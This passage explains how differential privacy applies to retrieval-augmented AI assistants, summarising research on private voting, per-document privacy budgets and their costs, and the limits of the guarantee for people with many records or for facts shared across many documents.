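Differential privacy also uses a budget, but it limits how much any single record can affect the answers. Take two stores $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the system, which must include some randomness. The system is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $Y$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in Y) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in Y) + \delta.$$

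The budget is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, the record does not affect the distribution of outputs, which is noninterference for that record.

This definition limits what anyone can learn by comparing answers with Dana's record to answers without it, the comparison that revealed her salary. It makes the average useless for a team of four, because her record moves the average from 50 to 60 and the assistant would have to add enough noise to hide that difference. In a company with 5,000 employees, one ordinary salary barely changes the average, so a little noise is enough.

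#### Private answers to one question

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, apply differential privacy to text. Their software randomly divides the retrieved documents into groups and gives each group to a separate copy of the model. Each copy votes on the next word, so one document can change only one vote. The software then adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winner.

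Every noisy vote uses some of the budget, so a long answer can exhaust it before the answer is complete. When Koga and colleagues asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, an early version of their system produced only "The Great Gatsby is a". Their improved version first checks whether the copies' output matches that of a model given no documents, and holds a noisy vote only when it doesn't. Most of "The Great Gatsby is a" then uses none of the budget, because a model can repeat the book's title from the question.

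*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2026) describes a method that privately selects common keywords from draft answers and gives only those keywords to the model that writes the reply. The reply cannot leak more than the keywords do, just as a reply written from a permitted value cannot leak more than that value does.

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five such systems. Koga and colleagues' method beats a model without documents mostly when $\varepsilon$ is at least 10 for a single answer, while Tang's does so from about 2. Most of the reported results for three of the five systems use an $\varepsilon$ near 10, and Zhang found no justification for that value based on real use. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a record as without it, so an observer who starts with even odds that the record is in the store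 could become 99.995% certain that it is. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit would be 73%.

#### Many questions

The privacy losses from separate answers add up, so the combined guarantee for 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 10$ each is only $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this total by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question uses the budgets of only those documents whose relevance passes a threshold. Once a document's budget runs out, the software excludes that document from later searches.

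With this method, Wu and colleagues answered 100 questions at a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. On two standard sets of questions, the answers were usually better than those of a model without documents. Repeating Koga and colleagues' method needed a total $\varepsilon$ above 1,000 for similar quality. Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that asks 30 questions to find out whether a particular medical record is in the store. The attack scored about 0.6 without protection and 0.5, the level of guessing, with protection.

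Zhang, who helped develop this system, points out that $\varepsilon = 10$ would allow a score of almost 1. The low score is therefore evidence about one attack on one store and does not follow from the guarantee.

Each document can also help answer only a limited number of questions, and in the main tests that limit was one. If a quarter of all questions draw on a document, it has an even chance of being used up in fewer than three questions. Employees who keep asking about the same few records would quickly use them up, although the assistant can repeat an earlier answer without drawing on the records again.

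Other systems use the whole budget once, to create an artificial version of the store. They can then answer any number of questions from that version without using more of the budget, but the answers cannot include any detail it lacks.

#### What the guarantee protects

Differential privacy protects the presence and contents of one record, which may not be enough to protect one person. If a patient has twenty records and $\varepsilon$ is 10 for each, the general guarantee for the patient weakens to $\varepsilon = 200$. Zhang notes that an assistant that shows its source documents loses the guarantee altogether, because showing a document reveals that it is in the store.

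The guarantee also does not cover facts that many records share. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, tested a private system on about 5,000 artificial medical records that mentioned invented diseases. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 5, its answers became reasonably accurate once at least 100 records contained similar information. Grislain wanted the system to share general knowledge while suppressing anything specific to one patient.

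A differentially private assistant suppresses details that appear in only one record but may reveal those that appear in many, and a company's secrets do not divide up this way. If a hundred memos mention a planned merger, the assistant may reveal it as general knowledge. It would suppress Dana's free meeting slot, which appears in only one calendar, even though the company has authorised the slot's release.
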